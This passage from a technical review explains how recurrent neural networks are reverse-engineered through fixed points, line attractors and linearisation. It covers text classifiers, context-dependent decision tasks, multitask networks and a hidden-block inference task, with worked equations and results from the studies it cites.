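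Trained networks rarely have exactly neutral eigenvalues, so the theorem usually applies. But it guarantees only some neighbourhood of the fixed point, and near a neutral direction that neighbourhood may be too small to contain the states that the network uses. For example, dx/dt = −0.001x + x³ has a hyperbolic stable point at 0 with a time constant of 1,000, but any state further than about 0.032 from 0 moves away because the cubic term is larger than the linear one.

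Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap but report that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. One likely reason is that linearisation remains reliable in the directions leading off a slow manifold, where the attraction back to it is strong. Movement along the manifold needs a separate check with the full equations. Sussillo and Barak checked this in their averaging network by running it from points on the slow plane for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for an ordinary trial. The long runs showed a slow flow organised by two apparent fixed points, but it was negligible over a single trial.

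### Exact solutions in ReLU networks

Networks whose only nonlinearity is the function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, do not require the numerical search. Each unit is either on or off, and for any given on/off pattern the update is linear. An analyst can solve exactly for the fixed point under that pattern, then check whether it lies in the region of state space where the pattern holds. If it does not, it is called a "virtual" fixed point and is not a fixed point of the network. However, 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

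In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) showed that a weight matrix of low rank R confines the feedback to R dimensions, so far fewer patterns matter. With 100 units and rank 2, the state can reach at most 5,051 regions, and solving the equations in each of them finds every fixed point. Pals and colleagues add that this could take less computation than an approximate search, which may miss some fixed points. The exact method becomes computationally demanding as the rank grows, however. At rank 5, the limit for 100 units is about 79 million regions.

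*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search called SCYFI for ReLU networks without this restriction. It solves the equations for a random on/off pattern. If the solution lies outside that pattern's region, SCYFI next tries the pattern of the region where the solution does lie. It repeats this until a solution lies in the region of its own pattern, then restarts elsewhere. SCYFI also finds cycles, which minimising q does not. Each point it returns is exact, and with enough restarts it almost surely finds them all, but there is no general rule for how many are enough. The evidence for its speed is mostly empirical, with stronger proofs only for special kinds of weights. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to continuous time.

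Exact solvers can still miss a slow manifold. For the ideal two-unit line attractor, the equations for the region where both units are on have infinitely many solutions. The matrix that SCYFI needs to invert then has no inverse, so the analyst can at least see that there may be a continuum of fixed points. After the 1% change, that region contains no fixed point, and an exact solver would correctly return only the point at the end of the line, omitting the slow line that holds the memory.

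### Training a network together with its linear approximation

Even with a complete list of fixed points, an analyst must still choose which one to linearise around at a given moment. The nearest is the usual choice, but it may not be the right one. Smith and colleagues addressed this by training two extra components alongside the recurrent network. The first, a small expansion network, takes the current state and returns a point e. The second, a linear system, computes the next state using the recurrent network's Jacobians at e. Because e changes with the state, the result is a switching linear dynamical system, a model that moves between different linear rules.

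The training objective includes the task error of both systems and two penalties. The first penalty is the squared distance between e and F(e), which pushes the expansion points towards fixed or slow points, and the second is the squared distance between the two systems' states. After training, the linear system can run through a whole trial by itself. In a three-bit memory task, it followed the recurrent network with much less error than ordinary linearisation, which started each step from the network's true state.

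The penalties encourage a good approximation but do not guarantee one, and they can change the network the analyst wanted to explain. An ordinary network trained on the three-bit task had stable points for the eight memories, with saddles between them. The jointly trained network used eight marginally stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and the points between them were also marginally stable. Smith and colleagues got the same result when they began joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The linear model therefore explains how memories switch in the jointly trained network, but not in the ordinary one. On two other problems, integrating one of two noisy signals and modelling neural activity during a monkey's arm movements, joint training did not dramatically change the fixed points.

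The gap in the Hartman–Grobman theorem also affects this approach. Smith and colleagues suggest that the penalties reduce the problem by favouring networks that linear rules describe well. An analyst can test this in each case by measuring how far the two systems diverge, but a small divergence on the tested inputs does not guarantee a small divergence on others.

### Tracing the boundaries between basins

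A linearisation describes the dynamics only near a fixed point, whereas the boundary between two basins can extend across the whole state space. In many systems this boundary is the stable manifold of a saddle, the set of all states that converge to the saddle. The manifold is invariant because trajectories that start on it stay on it, but it is not an attractor because states on either side move away from it. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes these boundaries.

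The algorithm starts from a saddle that SCYFI has found. Within the saddle's linear region, the stable manifold is flat, and the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 span it exactly. The algorithm samples points on this piece, runs the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions, and fits a flat or curved piece to them. Repeating this extends the manifold from region to region. The same procedure, run forwards from the unstable directions, gives the unstable manifold, which shows where states go after they leave the saddle.

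In a 15-unit network trained on a choice between two options, the two stable points lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the computed boundary, so a push slightly larger than that, in the right direction, should reverse the choice. A 25-unit model of a recorded neuron had a stable resting state and a cycle of repeated spikes. The resting state was 1.2 from the boundary and the lowest point of the cycle was 2.3 from it, so starting the spiking should take a smaller disturbance than stopping it at that point.

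A network can be run backwards only if each state has one possible predecessor, which may not be true of an ordinary trained network. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training, and applying it to 1% of the linear regions was enough to make the update almost fully invertible. The method cannot recover the boundary of a saddle that SCYFI missed, and in chaotic systems the manifolds may fold into fractals that no finite set of flat or curved pieces can represent. In the worst case the number of regions doubles with each additional ReLU, although trained networks seem to use only a small share of them.

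To check a computed surface, they measured how close states on it come to the saddle, compared with random states. The choice network scored 0.95 and the neuron model 0.76, where 1 is best. The check is least reliable when an eigenvalue is close to 1, because a state then needs many steps to reach the saddle and small numerical errors push it off the surface. Constructing the surface is harder when some directions are much slower than others, as they are around any slow manifold, because the sampled points spread out along the fast directions and barely cover the slow ones.

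## Adding up evidence in text classifiers

A recurrent network that labels a review as positive or negative reads it one word at a time, so its state has to carry whatever the earlier words contribute to the label. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the procedure from the previous section to such networks and concluded that they keep a running total of positive and negative words as the position of the state along a line.

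These small models from 2019 and 2020 do one narrow task, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites the line attractor as a result from an older kind of network. They are still a good test of attractor explanations because the task has a simple alternative solution. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and answers according to whether the total is positive. It ignores word order. If a network only adds up fixed word weights, it should perform about as well as this classifier but no better.

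### A running total on a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an LSTM, a GRU, a plain recurrent network and an update-gate network, which has a single gate that sets how much of the old state to keep. Their three datasets were 500,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each architecture, they found about 500 approximate fixed points with the input set to zero. In nearly every case, the points lay along a single curve.

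Their worked example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. After training, two or three dimensions held about 90% of the variance in its activity, far fewer than in an untrained network. When they started from random states the network had visited and switched off the input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The network is therefore usually close to a fixed point while it processes text, which makes the zero-input analysis more relevant than it might seem.

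At these fixed points, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, only the slowest mode therefore keeps most of the first word's contribution.

A word such as "delicious" displaces the state in many directions at once. Most of this displacement fades quickly, leaving the part that the slowest mode picks up, which lies along the curve of fixed points. The state therefore settles a little nearer the positive end. "Horrible" moves it towards the negative end, and a neutral word hardly moves it. The output weights also point along the curve, so the state's position on the curve gives the prediction.

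If z is that position and v is the push from the current word, the slowest mode follows approximately

z(t) = 0.999 z(t−1) + v(t).

Suppose that "delicious" has a push of 1, "horrible" has a push of −1.5, and all other words have none. In a review of 175 words with "delicious" at word 10 and "horrible" at word 100, z ends at −0.54. Swapping the two words changes this to −0.34. Simple addition would give −0.5 in both cases. The order makes little difference, and the network classifies the review as negative either way.

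Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words pushed the network's state at every fixed point. Positive and negative words pushed it in opposite directions, and neutral words barely moved it. The words were chosen by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier, so the measurement shows that the network and the classifier agree about clear cases, but it is weaker evidence about words whose meaning depends on context. Results were similar for the other architectures and datasets, except that the plain network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

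### More than two classes

In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) asked what replaces the line attractor when there are more than two possible answers. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks with 256 units on news articles, encyclopedia entries, star-rated reviews and comments labelled with emotions. In each case they found a region of slow points near the network's trajectories, and its shape depended on how the labels related to one another.

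With N mutually exclusive classes, such as "sports", "business" and "world", the region was a simplex of N−1 dimensions. A simplex is the simplest shape with N corners. It is a line segment for two classes (as in the sentiment networks), a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

The missing dimension comes from the last step of the classifier. A softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_N into probabilities:

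p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N)).

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Scores of (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) give identical predictions. A network therefore needs only the differences between scores, which N−1 numbers can specify.

Subtracting the average from each score removes the part shared by all classes, which doesn't affect the prediction. A word that adds one point to the first of three classes then has the effect (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and words for the other two classes have the same entries in a different order. These three vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Reading one word for each class returns the state to where it started. For N classes, the angle between any two vectors is arccos(−1/(N−1)), or about 109.5 degrees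 for four classes.

To test this, Aitken and colleagues built a toy language with one evidence word per class and one neutral word. They trained networks on versions with up to ten classes. For N classes, more than 95% of the variance in the hidden states lay in N−1 dimensions, and the angles between the output weight vectors matched the predictions. The hidden states of networks trained on three classes of real news articles also formed a triangle, though a less regular one. Most words hardly moved the state, but "football" pushed it strongly towards the sports corner.

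The softmax needs only N−1 numbers for N classes, but a network could still store more. The penalty on large weights during training discourages this. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every class does not change the predictions, so the penalty is smallest when those weights sum to zero. The output weights therefore tend to span N−1 dimensions whatever the recurrent dynamics are. The dynamics are better evidence for integration. The networks had two slow modes for three classes and three for four, all within the region of slow points, while the other modes faded after a few words.

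For star ratings, the manifold was a plane rather than the single line that ordered classes might suggest, whether there were three or five possible ratings. The plane's two directions corresponded roughly to sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or mild). In a second toy language, "awesome" scores 2 for sentiment and 1 for intensity, whereas "good" scores 1 and −½. Two uses of "good" have the same total sentiment as one "awesome", but their total intensity is −1, so the labelling rule gives them four stars rather than five. "Okay" scores 0 and −2 and is evidence for three stars. A simpler toy language with only a sentiment score matched the networks trained on real reviews less well.

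When a text can have several labels at once, each label is a separate yes-or-no decision. With two labels, scores of (3, 3) mean that both apply, and scores of (−3, −3) mean that neither does. The difference between the scores is zero in both cases, so the network can't discard their sum as it can with a softmax. For N labels it needs N numbers, and the slow region becomes an N-dimensional hypercube. Aitken and colleagues found a square for the emotions "admiration" and "approval" after resampling the comments so that all four combinations were equally common. They found a cube for three labels, but only in a toy language. With three real emotions, the slow region was roughly flat. They suspect this was because few comments had more than one of the labels.

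Word counts in the training texts predict much of this geometry. Aitken and colleagues tabulated how often each word occurs in texts of each class, with a row for each class and a column for each word. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns whose combinations best reproduce the columns. Two patterns were enough for three news classes. Two were also enough for five star ratings, where they accounted for more than 95% of the variation, because words that are common in five-star reviews also tend to be fairly common in four-star ones. In both cases the number of patterns matched the number of dimensions in the trained networks.

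The shape depends on the penalty on the weights as well as on the counts. As Aitken and colleagues increased the penalty, the plane for star ratings collapsed to a line and then to a point, with a sharp drop in accuracy each time. The tetrahedron for four news classes collapsed to a square. "Sports" was opposite "business" on that square in 26 of 30 networks, and opposite "science and technology" in the other four. Sports words count most strongly against these two classes (the evidence for sports has correlations of −0.81 and −0.61 with the evidence for them), so the word statistics also predict how the corners are arranged.

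As in the earlier sections, the points need only be slow compared with the task. In a network trained on three classes of news descriptions, which averaged 35 words, every point in the triangle moved by less than a tenth of 1/35 per word, or about 0.003. Some areas near the corners were slower still. Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether any of the points were exactly fixed.

### How much counting explains

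The linearised sentiment network should have tested the account directly, because it replaces the LSTM with the modes that supposedly produce its classifications. But its one-step errors of about 10% accumulated, as described in the previous section, and it classified reviews much worse than the LSTM. A linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so linear dynamics as such were not the problem.

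One reason for the failure is that a mode that preserves evidence also preserves errors along the line. If each step added an independent error of the same typical size, the total after 175 steps would be about 13 times that size, and if the errors all had the same sign, it would approach 175 times. The 10% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. It is a fraction of the whole state, so a rule that predicted no movement might do just as well after a neutral word.

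The accuracy of the original networks gives another way to ask how much counting leaves unexplained:

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain recurrent network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On Yelp, the bag of words misclassifies 6.63% of reviews and the LSTM 4.95%, so the LSTM makes a quarter fewer errors. The GRU makes over a third fewer. Counting words accounts for most of the correct answers, but the gated networks' advantage must come from something else.

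On IMDB all four networks score lower than the bag of words, so there is no advantage to explain. This does not prove that they were counting. The LSTM and the bag of words could disagree on nearly a quarter of the reviews and still have these scores, so comparing their answers review by review would be a stronger test. The IMDB scores also depend on training. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports 91.59% for an LSTM and 89.47% for a bag of words on the same dataset, which puts the network about two points ahead.

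The star-rating networks whose plane had collapsed to a point are harder to explain. None of their modes lasted as long as an average review, so they could not have added up evidence over the whole text in the proposed way. Their accuracy was poor but still above chance, and Aitken and colleagues did not know how they achieved it. Although these networks were heavily penalised, they show that a network can get some of this task right without the attractor manifold.

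### How "not" changes the words after it

If a network only adds up words, shuffling the words in a review should not change its output. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the Yelp test reviews and found that the gated networks lost about four percentage points of accuracy, which brought them close to the bag-of-words model, while the plain network lost almost nothing. Word order therefore accounts for roughly all of the gated networks' advantage over the bag-of-words model.

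To find out how the GRU uses word order, they looked for words that change the effect of later words. They started the network at a point on the line, gave it one of the 10,000 most common words, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed. A large change means the network will treat the next word differently. The search found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning".

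These modifiers push the state off the line, and it returns over the next five to ten words. Until it returns, the same word has a different effect on the running total. After "not", positive words count for less or count as negative, and negative words become more positive. After "extremely", both kinds count for more. Two dimensions captured 96.2% of these displacements, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. "Zero" and "five", which matter mostly when "stars" comes next, acted only on the faster dimension.

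An analysis of the line alone would have missed this mechanism. The sideways movements hardly appear in the two dimensions with the most variance, and they are too brief to show up in the slowest modes. In a toy language where "extremely" doubled the contribution of only the next word, the doubling depended on a single mode that faded almost immediately, and removing that mode eliminated the doubling.

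Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then intervened on the Yelp network by removing, after every word, the part of its state that lay in three modifier directions. The network could no longer distinguish "awesome" from "not awesome", but it still added up evidence. Its accuracy fell about as far as it did with shuffled reviews, whereas removing three random directions had a negligible effect. The original line-attractor study lacked this kind of causal evidence, in which changing a specific part of the state removes the predicted ability and leaves another intact.

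They also found that words at the beginning and end of a review count for more. Early words do because the network's starting state is far from the line and acts like the word "extremely". Removing the starting state's modifier component lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 test reviews. The last words count for more because each word has an extra effect that takes about 50 steps to fade. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review let this effect fade, and the network then classified 20 fewer reviews correctly.

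If these mechanisms are the whole difference between the network and a word counter, adding them to a bag of words should close the gap. In the improved model, the contribution of a word that comes s words after a modifier is

β(word) + α e^(−s/τ) β_mod(word),

where β is the word's ordinary weight, β_mod is a second weight that applies only after modifiers, α is the strength of the modifier and τ is its time constant. The full model allowed 400 modifiers and three sets of second weights. Suppose that "bad" has an ordinary weight of −1 and a second weight of 2, and that "not" has a strength of 1 and a time constant of 4.3. Directly after "not", "bad" contributes about +0.6. Ten words later it contributes −0.8, almost its usual value.

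On Yelp, this raised the bag of words' accuracy from 93.57% to 95.40%, and treating the beginning and end of the text specially raised it to 95.63%. The GRU scored 95.84%, so the improved model closed about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. On IMDB, the improved model scored 90.75%, which beat the GRU but closed only about 60% of the gap to the LSTM. The Yelp result is strong evidence that little else contributes to accuracy on that dataset. The IMDB result is compatible with other uses of word order, at least in the LSTM.

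Both mechanisms suit a task that requires one overall verdict. Aitken and colleagues say that pure integration cannot solve translation or language modelling, although it may be one component of a solution. A running total is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which need different translations.

### Short requests and rare intents

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) examines a task where the simplex prediction was less accurate. Intent detection sorts requests to a voice assistant by purpose, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. The first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents of nearly equal size, so under the simplex prediction the states should fill six dimensions. In networks with 20 units, four dimensions held 95% of the variance for the GRU and the plain network, and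 five for the LSTM. The number also varied with the size of the network.

The fixed points resembled a simplex even less. A search from more than 25,000 states found a few isolated points, of which three to five were stable, depending on the network, and several were saddles. That is too few stable points for each of the seven intents to have its own. Yet the states at the ends of the sentences formed seven clear clusters, each aligned with the output weights for its intent. The network gives its answer based on whatever state it is in when the sentence ends, and the stable points alone do not determine that answer.

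This result may be closer to the earlier ones than it appears. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues kept only points that moved by less than about 0.00014 per word, while the triangle Aitken and colleagues described includes points that move up to about 20 times as fast. The scale of the states differs between the studies, so the comparison is rough, but a cutoff this strict could reduce a slow surface to its few slowest points. It is also stricter than necessary for a request of about ten words, because the network only has to hold information for that long.

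The second dataset, ATIS, contains real enquiries about air travel, and almost 74% of them are about flights. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of the test requests correctly across 16 intents, although always answering "flight" would have scored 71%. Nine dimensions held 95% of the variance, compared with the 15 that a simplex with 16 corners would need. Common intents formed separate clusters, but most rare ones merged into a single dense region. The network saw only six requests about meals in training and misclassified all six in the test set. The dimension may be low partly because rare requests contribute little to the total variance, even if they have separate directions in the network.

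Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. In the first, the network does not group requests with the same intent in a region of their own, as happened with requests about meals. In the second, it does, but the output weights point elsewhere. For example, the network recognised only two of the eight questions about flight numbers, although they formed a fairly distinct cluster. It recognised six of the nine questions about aircraft, even though their cluster overlapped with others, because the output weights pointed at the centre of that cluster.

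This is a useful way to describe errors that don't show up in overall accuracy, but there is little evidence that it explains them. That evidence comes from one network and, for the rare intents, from only a few sentences each. The fixed-point search covered only SNIPS, so the ATIS results show where states end up but not which attractors, if any, bring them there. The account of the flight-number errors would be easy to test. If it is right, turning the output weights for that intent towards its cluster, with the rest of the network unchanged, should correct most of them.

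## Decision, memory and reward-learning tasks

Many decisions require a network to add up one kind of evidence while ignoring another that arrives at the same time, whereas a review classifier adds up every word it reads. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied such a task in monkeys and in a trained recurrent network. They explained the network with a line attractor and a direction in state space that determines which evidence reaches the attractor.

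### Two kinds of evidence, one decision

Two monkeys watched a display of moving red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The motion and colour could correspond to different targets, and the strength of each varied at random from trial to trial. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant evidence and only weakly on the irrelevant evidence.

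Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and carry out eye movements. A typical neuron's activity depended on the coming choice, the cue, the motion and the colour. A few neurons responded to only one of these, but they did not form a separate group. Cataloguing what each neuron responds to therefore did not show how the monkeys ignored the irrelevant evidence.

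Mante and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they treated the whole population's activity as one point in state space. They used regression to find four directions, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. As a monkey watched the dots, the state moved gradually along the choice direction, while motion and colour pushed it sideways along their own directions. The sideways push was only somewhat smaller when the evidence was irrelevant. Strong irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the choice, yet it pushed the state further sideways than relevant motion of medium strength did.

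This is hard to reconcile with the common view that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. It is also hard to reconcile with models in which the motion or choice direction rotates when the cue changes, because both directions stayed roughly the same. The colour evidence is less clear, since one monkey's colour signals were compatible with early filtering.

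To find a mechanism that fits these observations, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a constant context signal, and its output had to be +1 or −1 at the end of the trial. Although the training did not specify how the network should reach its answer, the network reproduced the main features of the recordings, including the sideways pushes. However, these pushes lasted until the end of the stimulus in the network but faded earlier in the monkeys.

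With the sensory inputs off, a fixed-point search found a row of fixed points in each context. Most had one eigenvalue close to zero and the rest strongly negative, so each row approximates a line attractor. A stable point at each end of the line corresponds to one of the two choices. Each line exists only when the matching context signal is on, so the two never exist together. During a trial, the state moves parallel to the line, at a distance that depends on the strength of the current evidence, and returns to the line when the evidence stops.

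### The selection vector

The two lines explain how the network stores its running total, but not how it selects the relevant evidence, because both kinds of evidence push the state along both lines. To study this selection, Mante and colleagues started the network at a fixed point and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse initially moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The state then kept moving in the same direction in the motion context, but moved back towards its starting point in the colour context.

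The difference comes from the selection vector, the left eigenvector that determines how much of an input the slowest mode retains. In Mante and colleagues' network, this vector changed with context so that it was always parallel to the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

The example Jacobian from the section on linearisation shows how this works if the sign of one entry depends on the context. The state's first coordinate is its position along the line, and its second coordinate decays:

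J_motion = [1, 0.5; 0, 0.5]

J_colour = [1, −0.5; 0, 0.5].

The line runs along (1, 0) in both contexts. The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. A motion pulse displaces the state by (1, 1) and a colour pulse displaces it by (1, −1), so both initially move it one unit along the line.

| Pulse | Motion context | Colour context |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5), then (1.75, 0.25), approaching (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5), then (0.25, 0.25), approaching (0, 0) |
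| Colour, (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5), then (0.25, −0.25), approaching (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5), then (1.75, −0.25), approaching (2, 0) |

Context changes how the second coordinate affects the first, but the second coordinate itself responds to a motion pulse the same way in both contexts, going from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. An experimenter who recorded only the second coordinate would wrongly conclude that context has no effect on how the network processes motion, because only an analysis of the whole system can show the difference.

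The network's weights stay the same when the context changes, but the Jacobian can change because the units are nonlinear. A constant context signal moves the state to a different region of state space, where some units respond more steeply to their inputs and others less steeply, which changes the effective strength of the connections between them.

The linearised dynamics predicted the full network's responses to the pulses well, so the account meets the second standard from the first section, successful prediction. The pulses changed the network's input and left its state and weights alone, so they do not amount to an intervention. They also started from fixed points, whereas in a real trial the evidence keeps arriving and holds the state away from the line. (For a fully nonlinear analysis of this task, Pellegrino and Chadwick instead measure how the set of possible states changes shape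 over time.)

### Is the line necessary?

Mante and colleagues also trained two variants of the network that had no line attractor. They trained the first to reproduce a decision signal that builds up even without evidence, as if the animal were under growing time pressure. In each context, this network had one stable point and a curve of slow points, along which its state drifted strongly towards the stable point. They trained the second on strong evidence without noise. It had a saddle point instead of a line attractor, and its state quickly moved away from the saddle point to one of two stable points.

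Both variants selected the relevant evidence as the original network did, with a slow direction and a selection vector that changed with the context. The explanation of selection therefore does not depend on an attractor manifold. A network needs a line attractor, or something close to one, to keep an accurate running total. The noise-free variant did not need a running total because its input indicated the right answer at every moment.

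It is less certain that the monkeys' brains work like the network. As *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains, under the line-attractor hypothesis an input i changes the running total by s · i, where s is the selection vector. A change of context could alter s, as in the network, or i. A change in i may be hard to detect. For example, if s is (1, 10) in both contexts, an input of (1, 0.1) adds 2 to the total, while an input of (1, −0.1) adds nothing, although the two inputs differ in direction by only about 11 degrees.

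*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys. Models in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics performed as well as models in which it subtly changed the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also starts from the problem that existing recordings cannot distinguish these two mechanisms. A selection vector can solve the task in the trained network, but this does not establish that the brain solves it the same way.

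### One network, many tasks

A network that learns many tasks could build a separate attractor for each, or it could reuse attractors across tasks. Researchers often study this with a battery of cognitive tasks that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes the network they used, which has 256 recurrent units. The network receives a fixation signal and two stimuli, each stimulus encoded by a ring of 32 units, and a similar ring of output units encodes its response.

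*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* found that recurrent networks trained on multiple tasks reuse parts of their dynamics, called motifs, across tasks. Motifs include attractors, decision boundaries and rotations of the state. Tasks that require memory of a direction, for example, share a ring. This makes an attractor explanation simpler, because a single ring can account for the memory period of several tasks. Marraffa and colleagues found that the ring in one of these networks is only a slow loop, so the tasks share an approximate memory that lasts long enough for all of them.

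In these batteries, the network performs one task at a time. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) studied a network that must perform many tasks at once using the same evidence. In the simplest version, each trial has a hidden point in a plane. A fixed random network scrambles 20 noisy observations of the point into a more complicated form before the main network receives them. For each of several lines across the plane, the main network must then output which side the point is on.

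The answers are all yes or no, but a good network has to give probabilities, and a probability contains information about distance. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, then after t observations the best estimate μ of the point satisfies

c · μ − b = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p),

where c is a unit vector at right angles to the line, b sets the line's position, p is the probability that the point lies on the positive side, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The left-hand side is the distance of μ from the line.

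Suppose σ is 0.2 and the network has received four observations, so σ/√t is 0.1. If it correctly gives a probability of 0.84 that the first coordinate is positive and 0.16 that the second is positive, these two probabilities determine the estimated position, which is about (0.1, −0.1). Without noise, the correct probabilities would be 1 and 0 for every point in that quarter of the plane, and the network would only need to store which quarter the point was in.

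Vafidis and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A network that gives optimal probabilities must encode an estimate of the hidden point if there is noise and the tasks cover every dimension of the space, which takes at least as many tasks as dimensions. With typical output functions, a linear decoder can approximately recover the estimate. When there are many more tasks than dimensions and the lines have random directions, the network represents the coordinates along perpendicular directions, called a disentangled representation.

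In a recurrent network trained on 24 such tasks, a search found fixed points spread over a two-dimensional sheet. At each point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the modes for the others decayed much faster, as expected for a two-dimensional continuous attractor. The representation also generalised well. A linear decoder trained on three quarters of the plane read out positions in the remaining quarter with a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder trained on all four quarters.

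When Vafidis and colleagues trained the network without input noise, it did not learn the sheet. Similarly, Mante and colleagues' noise-free variant learned a saddle where the original had a line. In both cases, the shape of the attractor depended on whether the training evidence was noisy enough to make a graded running estimate useful. An analyst comparing a trained network with a brain therefore has to match the noise as well as the task.

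The theorem concerns what the network's state encodes and does not require fixed points. GPT-2 transformers learned the same kind of representation and generalised better than the recurrent networks when there were few tasks. A transformer can attend to all earlier observations, so it does not need to carry an estimate in a state from step to step. The disentangled coordinates seem to come from the combination of tasks, while the recurrent network uses the sheet of fixed points to store them.

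### Inferring a hidden block of trials

Attractor explanations have weaker support in reward learning than in decision and memory tasks. For those tasks, researchers located fixed points in trained networks, and Mante and colleagues also checked that linearisation predicted the full network's behaviour. A comparable case in reward learning would need a network that learned from rewards, an attractor in that network and evidence that the network's behaviour depends on the attractor. The networks in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* come fairly close, since they learned from rewards and their activity converged when given blank input. Other studies often did not look for fixed points or used networks that learned in a different way.

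In *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) simulated a task in which a mouse reports whether a stimulus is on its left or right and is rewarded for correct answers. The trials come in blocks of 20 to 100, and in each block 80% of the stimuli appear on one side, either the left or the right. Nothing signals the start of a new block, so when a stimulus is faint, it helps to know which side has been more common recently.

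Schaeffer and colleagues' network had 50 units. At each step, it received a noisy observation from each side and a feedback signal, which was +1 after a correct choice, −1 after an error or timeout and −0.05 while it waited. It was almost as accurate as an ideal Bayesian observer given the same observations. It scored well above chance even when there was no stimulus, so it must have been using the block.

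Two dimensions accounted for about 89% of the variance in the network's activity. The state moved quickly along one direction, which represented the side of the current stimulus, and slowly along another, which represented the block. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted how the state moved in one step under different inputs and concluded that the network had a line attractor when there was no stimulus or feedback. The line lay mainly along the block direction, so the network could retain its estimate of the block between trials. It also tilted slightly towards the stimulus direction, which biased the next choice towards the more common side.

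They then trained a network of two units to copy the large network's position along these two directions. Writing S for the estimate of the side, B for the estimate of the block, L and R for the observations and r for the feedback, the small network is

S(t) = tanh(0.54 S(t−1) + 0.31 B(t−1) − 0.19 L + 0.20 R + 0.005 r)

B(t) = tanh(0.19 S(t−1) + 0.84 B(t−1) − 0.04 L + 0.04 R + 0.021 r).

Positive values stand for the right. With a suitable output scale, the small two-unit network was correct on 86.87% of trials, slightly more than the large network's 85.50%. But when Schaeffer and colleagues trained another two-unit network directly on the task, it failed to recognise the blocks, even with four times as many training steps.

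The equations let us check the line attractor. Near zero, where tanh is almost linear, the small network's recurrent weights have eigenvalues of about 0.975 and 0.405, which correspond to time constants of 40 steps and about one step. The line is therefore a slow manifold, and without observations both estimates decay to zero. A trial lasts at least two steps, so 40 steps cover at most 20 trials, the length of the shortest block.

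Some forgetting is useful because blocks end without warning. Suppose an ideal observer knows that the block changes with probability 0.02 after each trial. Without new evidence, the gap between its estimated probability of a right block and one half should shrink by 4% per trial, which gives a time constant of about 25 trials. A true line attractor would preserve evidence from earlier blocks indefinitely, so the network would be slower to detect a change.

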